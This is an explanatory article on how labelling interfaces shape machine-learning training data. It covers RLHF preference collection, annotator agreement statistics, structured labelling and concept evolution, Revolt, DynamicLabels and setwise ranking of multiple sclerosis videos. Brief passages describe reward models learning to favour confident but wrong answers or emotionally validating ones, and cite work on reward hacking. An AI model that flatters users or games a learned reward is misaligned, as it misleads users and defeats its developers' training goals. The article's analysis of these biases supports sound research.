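# How the design of labelling interfaces shapes the data that machine learning systems receive

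## Labels, annotators and the ways of asking

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples that already carry an answer, called a label. Many labels come from people, called annotators, who include crowd workers on paid platforms, specialists such as doctors, and ordinary users who file their own email. The labelling interface is everything an annotator sees and can do, including the items on the screen, the wording of the question, the available answers, their order and the tools. Changing any of these can change the labels, which are usually all the program receives from the annotator.

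A new interface can make labels more consistent, so that annotators agree more with one another or with their own earlier answers. It can also make labels more valid, so that they better measure the intended property, and it can improve what a model learns from them. These three effects are easy to confuse, but evidence for any one is weak evidence for the other two.

### From the screen to the loss function

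Image recognition offers the simplest case. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) describes how builders of large image collections query a search engine for "violin" and related words such as "fiddle", then ask crowd workers to confirm or reject each picture. A confirmed picture enters the dataset with the label "violin". During training, the model gives each class a probability, and a loss function computes a penalty for the mismatch with the label, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to "violin". A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty. The penalty does not reflect whether the worker hesitated or whether the instrument was actually a viola.

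A chatbot's answer has no single correct label, so developers ask annotators to compare answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare answers that the model produced, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that can score any answer. Finally, developers train the language model by trial and reward to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The reward model is often a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that gives a single number. In the final stage, it replaces the annotators by scoring answers that none of them have read.

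*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how one such dataset was labelled. The annotator reads a prompt and two responses and rates each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The annotator then chooses a preference on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3) and writes a reason for it. The team left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Annotators can decline to choose only by marking both responses as too bad to compare.

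Three to five people do this independently for each prompt. The team takes the three answers that lie closest together, averages them and rounds the result. It drops any task where those three answers span more than two points (about 10% of tasks). For example, answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. The interface doesn't let annotators choose a tie, but the average still rounds to zero in 22% of samples, as it does for −1, −1 and 1, and the team drops these too. This leaves 7,118 pairs.

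Ratings and comparisons are used with different loss functions. For ratings, the penalty is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the annotators' score. For comparisons, the penalty falls as the score of the preferred response rises above the score of the rejected one. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model both ways on the same prompts and responses, then tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with a known winner. Training on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and training on plain comparisons scored 91.5. Multiplying the comparison loss by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better", raised the score to 92.7. Using the same strengths as a required margin between the two responses' scores gave 91.5, no better than plain comparisons. These gaps of a point or so on one benchmark are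 too small to show which format is best. However, the plain comparison loss did not use the preference strengths that annotators had recorded, so an interface can collect information that is then left out of training.

### What each form of answer keeps

A category label records which class an item belongs to, but not to what degree. *Labelling* (2024), a University of Cambridge lecture on the human side of machine learning, warns that designers often divide a continuous property into classes because classes are easier to ask about, which leaves annotators with no good answer for items near a boundary. A missing option causes a similar problem, because an annotator who meets a corrupted file and has no "cannot rate" button must make up an answer.

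A score records how well an item meets a fixed standard. It also reflects how the annotator uses the scale, since one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. Scores are also too coarse to capture some differences. Wang and colleagues found that annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Pairwise comparison largely removes the effect of each annotator's personal rating scale, because someone who marks everything a point low will still put the same item first. But it doesn't record how good either item is. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and machine judges of multilingual answers, people who had marked both answers as containing invented material still chose a winner in 53% of cases. A reward model trained on such choices receives one answer labelled better and one labelled worse, with no sign that both were bad. Comparisons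 are also slow, since covering every pair among *n* items takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements per annotator (*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, 2025), or 4,950 for 100 texts. A simple choice also doesn't show how much better one item is than the other, though an interface can ask for this. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded comparisons trained better reward models than strict either-or choices.

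Setwise comparison, in which the annotator ranks three or more items, recovers some of the lost time. Ranking *k* items gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking five gives ten. These ten are not independent, because one misplaced item can make four of them wrong. A statistical method such as TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built to rate players of online games, can combine overlapping sets into a single scale.

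Attribute labels replace one broad question with several narrow ones. They record which property made an item good or bad, but not how much each property should count. Free text keeps the most information, including reasons the designer never thought to ask about, but somebody has to convert it before a loss function can use it, and the result may not improve the model. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write out the annotators' reasons before giving a verdict, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a model of the same type trained on the verdicts alone.

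Annotators can also act instead of judging, by demonstrating a task or correcting a bad attempt. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) defined six forms of feedback for simulated robots and vehicles and found that two loss functions were enough for all of them. Ratings and descriptions of features use a squared error loss. Comparisons between attempts or features, corrections and demonstrations are all converted to preferences, with the corrected attempt preferred to the original and the demonstration preferred to random behaviour. A correction is therefore reduced to a ranking of two attempts, which loses most of what the annotator did to make it. A program generated all the feedback in these experiments, so we cannot learn from them which form people find easiest or give most accurately.

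### Four kinds of judgement

Answers differ in the kind of judgement behind them as well as in their form. The University of Cambridge lecture sorts judgements into four kinds, though the list may not be complete.

Perceptual judgements, such as reading a handwritten digit, rely on the senses. The lecture attributes part of their apparent objectivity to selection, since MNIST, the standard collection of digits, contains no ambiguous shapes or non-digits. Expert judgements rely on training, as when neurologists assess patients with multiple sclerosis from video or social scientists code interviews. Experts too may lack a sharp definition of what they are labelling. Judgements of common human experience, such as naming the emotion on a face, treat the annotator as representative of people in general, although answers vary with age, gender and culture. Judgements of individual intent concern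 the annotator's own feelings or wishes. Nobody else can supply these answers, and the annotator may be unwilling or unable to report them reliably, which is why online shops look at what customers buy.

The lecture argues from this that labelling is a kind of programming, in which a label is an instruction, by example, to behave in a certain way in a certain situation. The statistical tradition behind supervised learning instead treats labels as noisy measurements of some underlying law, with the annotator as the instrument. The programming view fits a user who drags emails into folders and watches the software learn to do the same. The user decides what the folders mean, so a change of mind revises the program and isn't a measurement error. The view is a worse fit for a crowd worker who checks violins, because that worker follows somebody else's definition and an instrument maker could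 show the answer to be wrong. How to interpret a disagreement depends on which view applies. If two people file the same email differently, they have written two programs, and averaging them may produce one that neither wanted.

### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of consistency is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters them when one answer is common. Suppose two annotators each say yes to 70 of 100 pictures. They both say yes to 60, both say no to 20, and split on the remaining 20, so they agree on 80%. Two people who answered at random, but said yes equally often, would both say yes 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both say no 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. That is 58% agreement from chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the room above chance the annotators fill, with $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for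 chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An agreement rate of 80% would give a kappa of 0.60 if both annotators had said yes to half the items, but −0.11 if both had said yes to 90% of them. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of answers are therefore hard to compare.

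For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{annotators}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose one doctor scores three videos 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. They agree on the order and spacing, but the second doctor scores every video one point higher, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.67. A common variant leaves the annotator term out of the denominator and gives 1.0 for the same scores, so a reported ICC means little unless the reader knows which version was used.

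Both measures can also compare an annotator's labels with those the same person gives later. According to the Cambridge lecture, computer scientists seldom check this, but medical researchers do, because a clinician may apply different criteria when assessing the same patient twice. An annotator's idea of the class can also shift as they see more examples, which researchers call concept evolution.

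Agreement figures also depend on how researchers filter the data before computing them. Wang and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 on the raw preferences, 0.843 after they removed outlying answers and widely split tasks, and 0.878 after they also removed near-ties. No annotator changed an answer between these calculations. The last figure fairly describes the data used for training, but it is not the rate at which people agree about chatbot answers.

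### Consistent and still invalid

Agreement between annotators cannot detect an error that they all share. If none of the crowd workers can tell a viola from a violin, they will all label violas as violins, and their agreement, measured by kappa, will be perfect even though every viola in the dataset has a false label. Kovashka and colleagues mention this pair of instruments as a case where annotators may need specialist knowledge.

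The same problem can affect labels for chatbot answers, where it is harder to see. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most annotators do so, their labels will agree and the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher. A designer can also make labels more consistent but less valid by telling annotators to prefer the longer answer, which would push agreement close to 100% but make the labels a measure of length.

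Disagreement can also mislead by making useful labels look wrong. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) discusses the habit of treating the average label as the truth. By that standard, anyone far from the average counts as biased, including a member of the affected community who understands the example better than the other annotators. Filtering out outliers will then raise consistency but may remove the best-informed answer. Low agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are useless, because answers that scatter widely around the right value can still average out to it. Testing validity requires something from outside the set of labels, such as a physical measurement, a later outcome or a judge with better access to the facts.

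### What errors do to a learned score

To see how errors in comparisons reach a model, one needs the formula that turns choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives item A a score *a* and item B a score *b*, and takes the chance that an annotator prefers A to be

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(a - b))}$$

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. Predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves them all unchanged. Solving the formula for the score gap gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the observed share. The formula is one preference model, meaning one assumption about how people turn their values into choices, and other assumptions would give different scores for the same answers.

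Suppose that 90% of people truly prefer A to B, so the gap between them is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If one answer in five flips at random, through inattention or a misclick, A is chosen when a true preference for A survives (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or a preference for B flips (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). The observed share is then 74%, and the inferred gap falls to about 1.05. Adding annotators does not correct this, because the observed share converges to 74%. But A still wins, as does the truly preferred item in any other pair, as long as fewer than half the answers flip. Someone who knew the flip rate could also recover the true share, since (0.74 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.90.

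Research on noisy preferences usually assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped, according to *ROPO* (2024). This assumption is crude because it makes people err as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a gentler alternative, which divides the gap between the options in each pair by a temperature. If annotators get a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%, but they still rarely get very obvious pairs wrong. Both kinds of noise preserve the order of the options, and tests on reward models are broadly consistent with this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model scored 0.804 on RewardBench with a quarter of its training labels randomised and 0.757 with half of them randomised. Its score fell to 0.532, close to guessing, only when all the labels were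 random.

A systematic effect of the interface shifts choices in one direction, so it can reverse a ranking. Suppose 55% of annotators truly prefer answer A to answer B, a gap of 0.2 in log-odds, and the layout adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes second. If A always comes first, the gap becomes −0.3 and A wins only 43% of the time. Collecting more judgements on the same screen makes the wrong result more certain, but showing each answer first half the time returns A's share to about 55%.

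The order of the responses seems to have only a small effect on human annotators in the three studies here, though its exact size is unclear. In the data of Wang and colleagues, Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses, and the team could not separate that from the effect of order. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the positions were random. *PARIKSHA* repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time.

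Randomising the order of answers does not correct a bias towards a feature of the answers themselves, such as confident prose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under sustained strain might come to favour emotionally validating answers. If that happened in a fifth of annotations and raised the preference for such answers by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47, a score gap of about 0.12. Annotators working under the same conditions would share the bias, so checks on agreement would not detect it. They present this as a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and have no direct evidence that it occurs, but their arithmetic applies to any shared bias. Such a bias would also affect the chatbot trained with the reward model. In the idealised version of RLHF, a shift of Δ in the score gap multiplies the odds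 of the favoured answer by exp(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the shift of three percentage points in the labels would more than triple the odds that the chatbot gives the favoured answer.

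## Grouping and tagging web pages while the concept changes

Annotators often don't have a settled view of the concept they are labelling. The calculations about flipped answers and layout effects assumed that they do, and that the interface or a lapse of attention then distorts it. Someone who starts to sort web pages into "about gardening" and "not about gardening" may have a clear enough idea of gardening at first, but it won't settle whether to include a florist's shop, a farming video game or a news story about the rent on allotments. The annotator has to decide as each page appears, and may decide by page 150 that shops don't count, after labelling three of them as gardening in the first 20 pages.

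Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A concept is a person's abstract idea of the class they are labelling for, such as spam email or travel-related web pages, and it can change as they label. To help with this, the paper proposes structured labelling, in which annotators sort items into groups of their own making within the main categories. The researchers ran five experiments on concept evolution and structured labelling, including a controlled laboratory study.

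Concept drift is a change in the data, while concept evolution is a change in how a person labels it, which can happen even when the pages stay the same. Drift occurs, for example, when spammers start to write like banks. A filter trained on last year's mail will then fail, even though its user still means the same thing by "spam". The old labels were right for their time, and a developer can give those examples less weight. After concept evolution, the old labels reflect a view that the annotator has given up, but the pages are as useful as ever, so someone should relabel them.

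### Nine experts and the same 200 pages

Before building anything, the team checked how common the problem was. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk on this and related work, reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages in two sessions, four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points between experts, so the average expert changed about 37 labels. The experts knew how inconsistent labels affect a model, so ignorance of the consequences is unlikely to explain the changes.

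Corrected for chance, 81.7% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63 if an expert said yes to half the pages in each session, and about 0.43 if the expert said yes to a fifth of them.

Some of those 37 changes could be plain slips. To separate slips from a change of mind, the team used a chi-square test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. With two labels, let $b$ be the pages that went from yes to no and $c$ the pages that went from no to yes:

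$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Slips should happen about equally often in both directions. If 19 pages went one way and 18 the other, the statistic is 0.03, which gives no evidence that the boundary moved. If the split was 25 to 12, the statistic is 4.6, above the usual threshold of 3.84. Six of the nine experts changed their labels significantly by this test.

The other three experts may have changed their minds as well. If an expert came to accept some florist pages and reject an equal number of farming game pages, the test could not distinguish those changes from carelessness. The test also doesn't show why a boundary moved. The experts' concepts may have evolved, or they may have forgotten over four weeks where they had drawn the line. I'd guess both happened, but the two sessions alone can't separate the two causes.

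Either way, the model performs worse. A model that had learned the average expert's first-session labels perfectly would score 81.7% when tested against the same expert's second-session labels. A developer who saw that score might spend weeks trying to improve the algorithm, although no algorithm could have closed the gap.

### From two piles to many groups

Amershi illustrates the usual interface with the question "Is this a cat?" The annotator sees one item at a time and puts it into "Cat" or "Not Cat". The screen shows a count beside each category, such as 4 and 3 after seven items. An annotator who hesitated over a cat poster before labelling it "Cat" has no reminder of that decision when the next poster appears.

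Structured labelling keeps the main categories, which for web pages were yes, no and "could be", and adds groups inside them. The annotator drags each item into an existing group or starts a new one. In the cat example, the screen begins with "Definitely Cat" and "Definitely Not Cat". When the poster appears, the annotator starts a group for it and types the tag "Cat Poster". The annotator later adds groups for "Blogs" and "Lions". The tags help the annotator recall earlier decisions, and the groups keep similar cases together for review.

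Annotators can also move, merge and split groups. Suppose an annotator has put ten lion pages under "yes" and then decides that only domestic cats count. Dragging the "Lions" group to "no" changes all ten labels at once. In the ordinary interface, the annotator would have to remember the lion pages, find all ten and correct them one by one, which few people will do. If "Blogs" turns out to contain both diaries about pets and diaries that merely have a cat in the header, the annotator can split the group and move each part to a different category.

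The "could be" category lets the annotator put off a decision until they have seen more examples. A model with two classes can't use a third label, so somebody must eventually assign those pages to a class or leave them out of training. Leaving them out gives cleaner data, but the model then learns nothing from the pages that people hesitate over.

Suppose an annotator labels 20 lion pages that look alike to the model, marking the first ten as cats and the last ten as not cats. The model reaches its lowest total penalty by giving each page a probability of 0.5, which results in a penalty of about 0.69 per page. Nothing in the text of the pages will lower it, though a flexible model may memorise accidental differences between the two batches. If the annotator gives all 20 pages the same label, the penalty can fall almost to zero. Consistency could help a model in this way, but the penalty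 can fall just as far when the label is wrong.

### Letting the software suggest a group

Grouping is harder when the annotator doesn't know which pages are still to come. Whether a page about garden gnomes deserves its own group depends on how many more there are. The interface therefore shows similar pages beside the current one. The assisted version adds a short summary of each group and recommends a group for the current page.

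The patent *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning* describes how such suggestions can work. The summary offers search terms associated with a group's pages as a description of the group. The patent lists three elements that a system can use, alone or together, to make the recommendation.

One is TF-IDF, a way of weighting words. The software counts how often a word occurs on a page and multiplies the count by a measure of the word's rarity, usually the logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number that contain the word. In a set of 200 pages, a word found on ten of them gets a factor of about 3.0, and a word found on 100 gets about 0.7. Each page becomes a list of such weights, and cosine similarity compares two lists $x$ and $y$ by the angle between them:

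$$\text{similarity}(x, y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

The similarity between two pages is 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share no words. The shortest link defines a page's similarity to a group as its similarity to the closest member only.

Suppose only "lion", "zoo" and "football" matter, and a new page has weights of 3, 1 and 0. The "Lions" group contains a zoo page with weights 2, 2 and 0, and a page about a football team called the Lions with weights 3, 0 and 4. The new page's similarity is 0.89 to the zoo page and 0.57 to the football page. The shortest link sets the group's score, so the group scores 0.89 and the recommendation looks sensible. But a page about football that never mentions lions has a similarity of 0.80 to the football page, so the group scores 0.80 for it, and one stray page can thus bring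 in more like it. A group summary that includes "football" might alert the annotator, if they read it.

Pages with similar wording also don't always belong to the same class. A shop that sells cat posters and a vet's advice page can share most of their vocabulary, but the annotator may want only one of them in the class. The recommendation is least reliable for such borderline pages, which are the ones that groups are meant for. Annotators may also accept a suggestion simply because it is there, a risk with all labels that start from a machine's proposal.

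### What the controlled study found

The controlled study compared traditional labelling, structured labelling and the assisted version. According to Amershi, people using structured labelling revised their labels significantly more, labelled more consistently and preferred it to the traditional interface. Chi-square tests on consistency, number of groups and number of revisions gave values from 6.53 (p of about 0.04) to 20.19 (p below 0.001), each with two degrees of freedom, as expected for three conditions. These tests show that the conditions differ, but not which ones differ or by how much. The weakest result would not be significant if the usual 0.05 threshold were divided by three to allow for the three tests.

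These outcomes deserve different weights. The number of groups shows that people used the feature when they had it, whereas many annotation tools have features that go unused. The increase in revisions is partly a result of making revision easier. It fits the idea that annotators want to change earlier decisions and that the usual interface stops them, but a revision can also replace a good label with a bad one. Consistency bears most directly on the original problem, but it needs careful interpretation in the assisted version. If consistency is measured by how often similar pages get the same label, software that steers similar pages into the same group will raise it even when the annotator has thought no harder.

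Amershi gives no figures for speed or for how much consistency improved. Grouping adds work early on, when every group is new, and saves work later, when one drag replaces a search through old pages. Whether it saves work overall should therefore depend on how often the annotator's mind changes. For a class with a sharp definition, it may only add work.

Amershi also does not report any test of a model trained on these labels. The patent's claims include training as a step, but they describe an invention and are not evidence that the resulting model performs better. In the same talk, Amershi does report classifier performance for another tool, FeatureInsight, which helps people think of features, the measurable properties that a model uses. With that tool, visual summaries of the data led to better classifiers than raw examples did.

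Some of the annotator's output may also be useful outside ordinary training. Amershi suggests computing accuracy for each group. If a model gets all ten lion pages in a set of 200 wrong, its overall accuracy falls by only five percentage points, which is easy to overlook, but its accuracy on the "Lions" group is zero. The patent also describes a database that records how long the annotator took to place each item and write each tag. These times capture some of the hesitation that is missing from an ordinary label, though a slow answer may only mean that the annotator was interrupted.

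### Consistent with the annotator's own groups

I think grouping makes labels consistent with the annotator's groups without making them correct, so it changes the pattern of errors as well as their number.

If the right answer for all 20 lion pages is no, an annotator who judges each page separately, with an independent 70% chance of being right, will make about six errors. A model that can't tell the pages apart will follow the majority of the 20 labels, which is right about 95% of the time. If the annotator instead makes one decision for the whole group, again with a 70% chance of being right, the expected number of errors is still six, but there is a 30% chance that all 20 labels are wrong, and the model with them. On these assumptions, judging pages separately produces less consistent labels but trains a better model.

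The assumptions favour separate judgements, though. Someone who sees 20 lion pages together and stops to think about lions may do better than 70%. And the errors that concept evolution produces aren't independent. If the annotator counted lions as cats for the first two-thirds of the session and then changed their mind, about 13 labels will be yes and 7 will be no, so a majority vote gives the answer the annotator abandoned. Grouping helps in that case because the annotator can apply the latest decision to the earliest pages. So the value of grouping depends on whether the inconsistency comes from momentary slips or from a changing idea. The test of symmetry suggests that a changing idea mattered for at least six of the nine experts.

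Whether a labeller's latest decision is right depends on who defines the concept. People who file their own email set the standard themselves, but an expert who labels pages for a search engine works to a standard set by the company or its users. If the expert puts a tidy group of 15 "Florists" pages on the wrong side, all 15 labels are wrong.

The heading is still useful because another person can read "Florists: no" and object to it in a few seconds, whereas finding the same disagreement in a list of 200 separate answers would take a long time. Grouping makes a decision easy to see and reverse, though it doesn't make the decision right.

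They don't make the model equally visible. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* criticises structured labelling because users can give information only by labelling single items or groups, so it is not always clear what the model has learned. For example, the annotator sees the word "Lions", but a model trained only on the main categories receives ten examples marked no. If it learns to reject them because they contain the word "savanna", it may also reject pages about the domestic cat breed of that name. The assistant addresses an earlier step by helping analysts work out which labels to use for a large collection of documents. An analyst with a good set of labels would still need to test what the model learned from them.

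### Leaving the boundary until later

If the people who label are different from the person who defines the concept, the interface could give each a separate job. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) does this with crowd workers. Usually the requester, the person who pays for the labels, writes guidelines beforehand to cover every doubtful case. *Revolt* argues that this is often impractical even for concepts that seem simple. When guidelines leave a gap, workers fill it in different ways. Screening workers or searching for poor work won't help when careful workers understand the question differently, and it can lead the requester to reject honest work.

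Some arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose 40% of workers think that a lion is a cat in the intended sense, three workers label each picture and the majority wins. The chance of a yes for any one lion is

$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.35$$

About nine of 25 lions enter the dataset as cats, even though every worker applied their own definition correctly. Hiring more workers per picture would result in nearly all the lions being labelled "not cat". The labels would then be consistent, but they would reflect what most workers happened to assume, which may not be what the requester needs.

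Revolt replaces the guidelines with three stages, called Vote, Explain and Categorize. Several workers first label each item independently, and the item keeps its label if they all agree. If they disagree, they explain their choices, for example "this is a drawing, not an animal". They then read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into existing or new categories. The requester receives the undisputed items with their labels and the disputed ones in named groups, and decides which label each group should get.

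Suppose workers label 1,000 pictures as "cat" or "not cat". They agree that 550 show a cat and 390 don't, but they split over 35 cartoon cats and 25 lions. The explanations lead to one group for the cartoon cats and another for the lions. One requester wants to help people find pictures of domestic cats, drawn or photographed, while another wants to find real animals of the cat family.

| Group | Pictures | Domestic cats, drawn or photographed | Real animals of the cat family |
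|---|---:|---|---|
| Undisputed cats | 550 | yes | yes |
| Undisputed non-cats | 390 | no | no |
| Cartoon cats | 35 | yes | no |
| Lions | 25 | no | yes |
| Total labelled yes | | 585 | 575 |

The two training sets have nearly the same number of cats but differ on 60 pictures. Each requester made two decisions, and neither needed new work from the crowd. Ordinary labels would not have marked those 60 pictures, so the second requester would have had to search for them among the 1,000.

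The example assumes, too generously, that every lion reaches its group. If 40% of workers count lions as cats, three voters will agree by chance on 28% of them, so about seven of the 25 lions would never reach the later stages. Roughly two would enter the data as cats and five as non-cats, and a requester who later moved the "Lions" group to yes would not correct those five. An ambiguity that no worker notices is worse, because the requester never learns that there was a choice. Using more voters per item reduces chance agreement but costs more, and the ambiguity still goes unnoticed if all the voters come to the task with the same assumption.

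Chang and colleagues found in experiments that Revolt produced high-quality labels without guidelines but cost more than traditional crowd labelling. They point out that a requester can reuse the groups to try other boundaries without collecting new data. Whether this justifies the extra cost depends on how often the requester changes the boundary. If one run of Revolt cost three times as much as one round of guided labelling, the two would cost the same when the requester needed a third definition. If the definition never changes, the requester gains little for the extra money except the time saved on writing guidelines.

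They also compared Revolt with versions in which workers didn't collaborate. The collaborative version reached higher accuracy at lower cost, which suggests that exchanging explanations accounts for part of the improvement. These results measure more than consistency, because accuracy has to be judged against a boundary. The requester still chooses that boundary, and accurate labels under it don't establish that a model built on them will serve anyone well.

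### When the list of labels has to change

A requester with a yes-or-no question can move groups between the two answers, but when there are many classes, the classes themselves may be wrong. In *DynamicLabels*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) note that earlier work on Revolt covered only two classes, and they built a system for revising a whole set of labels. They first interviewed eight practitioners who had created label sets from scratch for material such as receipts, chat messages and supermarket products. Even those with reference lists or experts to consult had needed several rounds of revision. The practitioners found it hard to get fresh opinions at scale and to decide how to use them.

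In DynamicLabels, the practitioner supplies a first list of labels. Crowd workers make up their own labels for the items and also annotate the items with the practitioner's list. The practitioner then sees how many items the list covers, how many caused disagreement between workers, which pairs of labels they confused and what they suggested.

An illustration of the system starts with the labels "forest", "building", "mountain", "sea" and "street" for 200 landscape pictures. Every picture fits some label, but workers disagree on 50, and 30 of these conflicts are between "building" and "street". The practitioner can test the effect of a crowd label such as "city" before adopting it. One candidate list covers 190 pictures with 20 conflicts, and another covers all 200 with 25. Choosing between them requires judging whether five fewer conflicts are worth leaving ten pictures without a label.

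A bad list of labels can also score well on these figures. A single label, "outdoors", would cover all 200 pictures with no conflict, but a model would learn nothing from it. Merging two labels can never create a conflict between workers who agreed before, so a practitioner who looked only at conflicts would keep merging. Measuring conflict helps to find labels whose meaning people disagree about, but a practitioner needs to know what the model is for before deciding whether to merge the labels, split them or explain them better.

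In a two-day study, sixteen practitioners used DynamicLabels and an ordinary crowd annotation system on natural scenes and event fliers. Park and colleagues report that DynamicLabels helped the practitioners understand the feedback, explore alternatives and notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. This supports the claim that crowd feedback improves the revision process. It is weaker evidence that the final label sets are better, and the reported benefits don't include a more accurate model.

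### Grading outputs before the criteria exist

People who grade the output of language models also revise their standards as they go. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They studied developers who want to check a model's answers automatically, using short programs or instructions to another language model. Their interface, EvalGen, suggests criteria and generates several candidate checks for each. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of answers by hand, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades.

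This arrangement requires the developer to know what a good answer is. The practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade the answers, but they often developed those criteria partly by grading. The study was qualitative and included only nine practitioners, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Despite its name, criteria drift is closer to concept evolution than to concept drift, because the grader's standard changes. If a developer using EvalGen grades ten answers under one idea of "concise" and ten more under a stricter one, the system will look for a check that satisfies both sets, and the check it selects may match neither idea. Structured labelling could help, although EvalGen's study didn't test it. The developer could group the graded answers by the reason for each grade, so that when a criterion changes, they can find all the answers whose grades depended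 on the old version.

Even with regrouping, developers would need to keep checking new outputs. Shankar and colleagues also found that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. People don't write rules against kinds of mistakes they haven't thought of. A collection of web pages can stay fixed while the annotator decides what the concept means, but a developer who changes the model gets new answers, possibly with new faults. The developer may then need a criterion for which the earlier grades contain no examples.

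## Sorting patient videos in sets

Structured labelling helps people decide where a class ends, but some properties have no natural boundary. A hand tremor can be barely visible, severe or anything in between, and a doctor who scores it from 0 to 4 has to remember the boundary between 1 and 2 from one patient to the next. In *Setwise Comparison*, Sarkar, Morrison and colleagues (2016) avoided these boundaries by asking neurologists to put small sets of patient videos in order of severity. An algorithm then combined the sorted sets into one score per video.

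The work was part of ASSESS MS, a computer vision system that Microsoft, the drug company Novartis and three university hospitals developed to track multiple sclerosis (MS). MS is a chronic disease of the central nervous system that can cause tremor, swaying, numbness and paralysis. Its course is hard to predict, so doctors want to notice small changes in how a patient moves. They usually rely on the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS). In one of its exercises, the Finger Nose Test, the patient stretches out an arm and then touches their nose, and the doctor scores symptoms such as tremor, usually from 0 to 4. The scale has few levels so that doctors can agree more easily, but small changes may not alter the score. Doctors still often disagree with one another and with their own earlier scores.

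ASSESS MS records the exercise with a Kinect, a camera that captures depth as well as colour. Software turns the recording into movement features, and a model learns to predict a score from them. Training the model requires a single number for each video. ASSESS MS was supposed to improve on the inconsistency of EDSS scores, so the team needed a better way to collect neurologists' judgements than using those scores as labels.

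### Scores, then pairs

The team first tried to make ordinary scoring more consistent. Four clinicians independently scored 100 videos, explained their criteria aloud and agreed on a joint score for each. Each clinician then scored several hundred videos, including some of the agreed ones from their own clinic. They took a median of 3.3 seconds per video, but matched the agreed score only 23% to 69% of the time. If all five possible scores were equally common, random answers would match 20% of the time.

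According to the University of Cambridge lecture on labelling, the team couldn't use the usual remedies for noisy labels. They couldn't use crowd workers because the task needed experts, or average across labellers because of patient confidentiality. Correcting for each clinician's habits wouldn't work either, because the habits changed with practice.

Next, 11 neurologists compared 50 videos in pairs. For each pair, they chose the patient with the greater disability or marked the two as equal. The ICC was 0.71. Comparing videos was probably more consistent than scoring them, although an ICC and a rate of exact matches aren't directly comparable. The neurologists could also distinguish at least one extra level of ability within each whole-number score.

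Sarkar and colleagues also report that averaging across two neurologists raised the ICC to a median of 0.96. That looks too high. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ people, each with reliability $r$, is

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

With $r$ at 0.71, the formula gives 0.83 for two people and 0.96 for all 11, so the reported figure may be for the whole group.

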